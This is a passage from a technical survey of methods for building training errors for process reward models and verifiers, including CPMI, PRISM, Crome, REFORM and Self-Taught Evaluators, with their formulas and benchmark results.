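$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \frac{(-1)^{\lfloor\sqrt{n}\rfloor}}{\sqrt{n}},$$

whose terms don't alternate one by one. (Juneja and colleagues call the series conditionally convergent, but it diverges, because each run of terms with the same sign adds up to about 2.) They suspect that the 8-billion-parameter generator rarely manages to write errors of this type. In line with that, enlarging the generator improved results more than enlarging the PRM.

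One favourable piece of direct evidence comes from a subset of PRM800K's human-labelled steps, which contain natural errors. APRM had the highest accuracy, precision, recall and F1 of the PRMs compared on these steps. So training on hard errors can help with natural ones, even if the two kinds differ.

OpenAI researchers used a similar idea earlier, in their 2024 work on prover-verifier games. They trained a model to write both correct and deliberately wrong solutions that a small verifier would accept, and retrained the verifier on those solutions. Their main aim was to make correct solutions easier for people to check.

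### Sampling wrong answers from the model

Lee and colleagues rate a step by how far it raises the probability of the right answer relative to a model's own wrong answers, with edits only as a fallback. Their method, contrastive pointwise mutual information (CPMI), labels the steps of solutions that language models wrote, so the steps contain natural errors. If $q$ is the problem, $s_i$ the step, $A$ the right answer and $\tilde A_1,\dots,\tilde A_M$ are wrong answers, the label is

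$$r_i = \log\frac{p(A\mid q,s_i)}{p(A\mid q)} - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log\frac{p(\tilde A_m\mid q,s_i)}{p(\tilde A_m\mid q)}.$$

Suppose a step in the pens problem is based on a misreading of the question, in which the school receives 15 more pens. This halves the probability of the right answer, 33, and doubles that of 63. The label is −1.39 if 63 is the only wrong answer used, but only −0.69 if an editor supplies 34 instead, because the step doesn't change the probability of 34. Wrong answers that the model tends to reach can therefore expose mistakes that a slightly altered number can't.

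The wrong answers matter a great deal. Lee and colleagues trained PRMs on each half of the formula separately. On natural solutions to MATH problems, the PRM trained only on the right answer's term had an AUC of 0.419, worse than guessing. The PRM trained only on the wrong answers' term had an AUC of 0.725, compared with 0.765 for the full formula.

The method also took only 16% of the time and 2% of the generated text that repeated sampling needed to label the same data. The PRM trained on CPMI labels scored 34.6 on ProcessBench, compared with 27.7 for one trained on sampled labels. But the two were almost equally good at ranking correct steps above wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.759 for the PRM trained on sampled labels.

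It's less clear how natural the wrong answers are. Lee and colleagues gave the model the right answer and asked it for plausible wrong ones, if necessary by changing a number by 1, 2 or 10%, so at least some of the errors are deliberate. They also didn't compare sampled wrong answers with edited ones, so the benefit of sampling remains a reasonable guess.

### Moving a correct step

Agrawal and colleagues create errors by replacing a step in a solution with a later, correct step from the same solution. The replacement has the same author and style as the original step, which avoids the artifacts of synthetic edits. They decided against using errors generated by an adversarial model because those need extra generation, filtering or human checks.

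The PRISM training method starts with about 26,000 pairs of correct and wrong steps from PRM800K, and adding early steps brings the total to about 220,000. The process reward model (PRM) trains on a pairwise loss, beginning with pairs it already separates easily and moving to closer ones. PRISM leaves out any pair in which the PRM already prefers the wrong step, because such pairs make training unstable. However, these are exactly the cases in which the PRM gives too much credit to a wrong step.

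The results on PRMBench, whose errors GPT-4o injected, show what the early steps add. All rows use the same starting model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B.

| Training | Wrong steps accepted | Correct steps rejected | PRMBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 69.3% | 4.3% | 65.5 |
| Labelled pairs only | 60.6% | 7.2% | 67.3 |
| Early steps added, but steps judged singly | 67.0% | 6.0% | 65.6 |
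| Labelled pairs and early steps (PRISM) | 47.1% | 12.7% | 68.0 |

Adding early steps to the training data made the PRM much stricter but raised its overall score by only 0.7 points over training on the labelled pairs alone. The largest gain in any of the nine categories was 2.8 points, for circular reasoning, in which a step relies on something the solution hasn't yet established. Of the nine faults, this is the most similar to a step that comes too early. With the ordinary loss, which judges each step on its own, the early steps hardly helped.

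PRISM did not improve the PRM on ProcessBench, where the errors are natural. After the third round of training, the PRM found 66% of the errors on average, up from 62%, but it passed only 80% of the correct solutions, down from 89%, and its average F1 score fell from 73.0 to 72.3. Agrawal and colleagues say PRMBench showed the same pattern. The change looks more like a stricter threshold than a better ability to find natural errors.

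The paper reports better results when PRISM is used to choose among solutions or guide a search. In reinforcement learning with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, replacing the original PRM with PRISM raised accuracy on GSM8K from 31.2% to 42.5% but lowered accuracy on Olympiad problems from 5.0% to 4.0%. The experiments didn't include a PRM trained on edited steps, so they can't show whether avoiding edits caused any of these gains.

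### Editing both answers

Another remedy is to use edited answers as both the preferred and the rejected answers, so that the traces left by editing appear on both sides. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called Crome, designed mainly to stop reward models from favouring length and formatting. For each existing preference pair, a language model identifies the qualities that matter for the question, such as factual accuracy or relevance. It then rewrites the weaker answer to improve one of these qualities and the stronger answer to damage one. The improved answer is preferred to the original weak one, and the original strong answer is preferred to the damaged one.

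This works against injection signatures because an edited text can now be either the better or the worse answer. In the earlier worked case, a verifier that rejects any text with a signature ranked 97.5% of injected pairs correctly. If half the edited texts are improvements, its accuracy falls to 50%. The two kinds of edit have to be closely balanced, though. If 70% of the edited texts are damaged, the same verifier is right 69% of the time, so training still rewards detecting signatures. Crome may upset the balance because it keeps only new pairs that an ordinary reward model ranks wrongly or with little confidence, and this filter may keep pairs with improved texts and pairs with damaged texts at different rates.

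Improvements and damage can also leave different traces. An improved answer may be longer, for instance, while a damaged one may contradict itself. Crome addresses part of this problem with tied pairs, which put the same two answers under an unrelated question. Neither answer is any use there, so the reward model should give them equal scores. With a score gap $\Delta$, the loss for such a pair is

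$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(\Delta) + \log\sigma(-\Delta)\big].$$

The loss on a tied pair is lowest, at 0.69, when the two scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2. A reward model that penalises an odd phrase wherever it appears will therefore have a higher loss on the tied pairs. The model could still learn to penalise the phrase only in answers that fit the question.

Srivastava and colleagues tested Crome on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. With Gemma-2-9B as the base model, accuracy was 81.2% with the original pairs alone and 87.8% with Crome. An earlier method that also pairs answers with the wrong questions reached 82.5%. Most of the gain came from safety and reasoning, and accuracy on easy chat questions fell slightly. With Qwen2.5-7B, Crome beat the earlier method by only 1.1 points. Every version of Crome with tied or equivalent answers did better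 than the version without them.

In one test, Crome and an ordinary reward model each selected the best of 32 unedited answers by Gemma-2-9B. GPT-4 judged Crome's selection better in 44.8% of cases, the other model's better in 21.9%, and the rest tied. This is good evidence that the method helps with unedited answers, although GPT-4's judgments may reflect style as well as correctness.

### Searching for answers that the reward model misjudges

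APRM trains a separate model to find a verifier's weak points, but a search can also use the reward model's own scores. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, do this for preferences about helpfulness and safety. To produce a bad answer with a high score, they start with a model trained on reversed preferences, $\pi_-$, which tends to write bad answers. At each position $i$, they take its $k$ most probable next tokens and choose the token $t$ that maximises

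$$r(x, y_{<i}\,t) + \alpha \log \pi_-(t \mid x, y_{<i}),$$

where $r$ scores the answer so far and $\alpha$ sets how much fluency counts. The result counts as a failure if it scores higher than the good answer in the original pair. They generate good answers with undeservedly low scores in a similar way, using a model trained on the normal preferences.

The method, called REFORM, produces these variants for only 5% of the training pairs and adds them to the data. The retrained reward model handled padded, repetitive or misspelled answers better, but did slightly worse when harmful words appeared in capitals. On ordinary test pairs, its accuracy fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on another. Each dataset had 512 test pairs, so these drops amount to three and nine pairs and could be due to chance.

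This search can mislabel good answers as bad, because the supposedly bad answers that score highest are also the most likely to be good. Suppose 10% of the answers from the reversed model are acceptable, and the reward model gives high scores to 80% of the acceptable answers and 10% of the bad ones. Then 47% of the high-scoring answers would be acceptable, and training on them as negatives would teach the reward model to reject acceptable answers. Pathmanathan and Huang had two language models check whether the answers they found were of the intended kind, with good results on average, but they trained on the answers without collecting new labels. APRM runs the same risk whenever its automatic check makes a mistake.

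REFORM was much better than random changes or prompted edits at finding good answers with low scores. The simpler methods did about as well at finding bad answers with high scores, which is the case that matters for injected errors.

### Answering a slightly different question

A good answer to one question can be a wrong answer to another. *Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov and colleagues at Meta, 2024) uses this idea to train a judge, a verifier that compares two answers in writing and then names the better one. A language model first answers a user's request normally. It then writes a closely related request with a different meaning and answers that one as well as it can. The second answer becomes the rejected answer to the original request.

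For the pens problem, the altered question could say that the school receives 15 more pens. A good answer is then 48 + 15 = 63, with wording that fits the addition throughout. This is the misreading of the original question that was hard to produce by flipping a sign.

To train the judge, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the researchers sampled 15 written judgements for each pair and kept one that reached the right verdict. If none did, they dropped the pair. They then used the improved judge to write the next round of judgements, and so on. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 75.4% to 83.9% after one round and 88.3% after five. The same procedure with human-labelled pairs reached 87.0% at best.

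Negatives can also be made by asking a model directly for a bad answer. Training on these answers raised the score by 5.3 points to 80.7%, while training on answers to altered questions raised it by 8.4 points to 83.8%. One likely reason for the difference is that a model answering an altered question hasn't been told to be wrong, so its answer is as fluent and confident as the correct one.

The gain depends on the test. The biggest improvement on RewardBench, from 58.9% to 84.2%, was in a category of difficult chat questions. Many rejected answers in that category reply to a similar but different request, which is the type of error the judge was trained on. On HelpSteer2 and MT-Bench, which contain ordinary answers with human judgements, the gains over five rounds were 5.5 and 1.1 points. The method doesn't train the judge to catch a wrong calculation, because the rejected answers are supposed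 to be correct replies to their own questions.

### The price of natural errors

Collecting natural errors might avoid the gaps in these substitutes, but natural errors are hard to label. Xie and colleagues measured how accurate step labels are when a program infers them from final answers, as Math-Shepherd does. They had seven models continue partly finished solutions eight times each, and compared the resulting labels with human ones from PRM800K. The labels were right only 61% to 67% of the time. Labelling every step in PRM800K correct would be right 73% of the time, although the share may differ in the subset they used.

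Using a stronger model to label steps doesn't solve the problem. Labels from a 32-billion-parameter model were 63% accurate, and those from a specialised 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model were 66% accurate. A strong model can correct an earlier mistake and still reach the right answer, which makes the wrong step look correct. A weak model can fail to reach the right answer after a correct step, which makes that step look wrong.

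Xie and colleagues correct the labels in two stages. A language model first checks whether a successful continuation explicitly revised the step in question. If so, that continuation no longer counts as evidence for the step. This raised accuracy to between 67% and 71%, depending on the model, when the larger of two judges did the checking. They then train a PRM and compare its score $r$ for each step with the current label $y$. Where the two differ by more than a threshold $\delta$, the score replaces the label:

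$$y' = \begin{cases} r & \text{if } |r - y| > \delta,\\ y & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

They retrain the PRM on the new labels and repeat the process. The effect on ProcessBench was large. Each case used the same base model and the same 128,000 solutions.

| Labels | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred from final answers | 30.4 | 71.5% |
| After removing self-corrected continuations | 44.3 | 74.7% |
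| After repeated relabelling as well | 57.4 | 75.9% |

Natural errors with bad labels thus produced a poor verifier, and better labels nearly doubled its score. But the best PRM still chose answers no better than a majority vote, which was right 75.8% of the time without any training. Relabelling can also reinforce the PRM's mistakes, because if it confidently scores a certain kind of wrong step as correct, that score will overwrite a correct label and be used in the next round of training. Injected errors avoid this problem because their labels don't depend on the verifier's scores.

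### Mixing constructed and ordinary examples

Exact labels and realistic errors are hard to get from one source, so researchers often combine constructed examples with natural ones. Several studies that did this trained the same model with and without the constructed examples.

| Study | Starting data | Test | Without constructed examples | With them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrawal and colleagues | Human-labelled steps | PRMBench | 67.3 | 68.0 |
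| Srivastava and colleagues | Existing preference pairs | RewardBench | 81.2% | 87.8% |
| Wang and colleagues | Human-labelled pairs | RewardBench | 85.6% | 83.3–85.8% |
| Pathmanathan and Huang | Human-labelled pairs | Ordinary pairs, two datasets | 63.3%, 68.8% | 62.7%, 67.0% |

Crome is the only method here with a large gain, and the only one that edits both sides of a pair and adds tied pairs. The arrangement of the pairs may therefore matter as much as the realism of the errors. But Crome also started with a weaker reward model than the judge in the third row, so it had more room to improve.

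For preference pairs, the ratio of altered-question pairs to human-labelled ones seems to matter little. Wang and colleagues tried five mixtures. Ratios of 5:1 and 1:2 both gave 85.8%, 1:1 gave 84.2%, and 2:1 gave 83.3%, which shows no trend. The best result was only 0.2 points above human-labelled data alone. A mixture can therefore match human-labelled data while using far fewer human labels, at least on this test.

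Natural errors still had an advantage in the subject they came from. Wang and colleagues trained one judge on right and wrong solutions sampled from a model on GSM8K, and another on altered-question pairs about general reasoning. The first scored higher on RewardBench's reasoning category, 83.0% against 81.6%, but the second scored higher overall, 83.5% against 79.3%. The training sets differ in both topic and kind of error, so this doesn't show which kind is better, but it suggests that judges learn different things from each.

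The order of training matters more when errors are rare, as the two-phase bug detectors described earlier showed. None of the studies in the table trained on constructed errors first and then on natural ones, although that order would suit a verifier that has plenty of constructed errors to train on but only a small, carefully labelled set of its policy's own mistakes.
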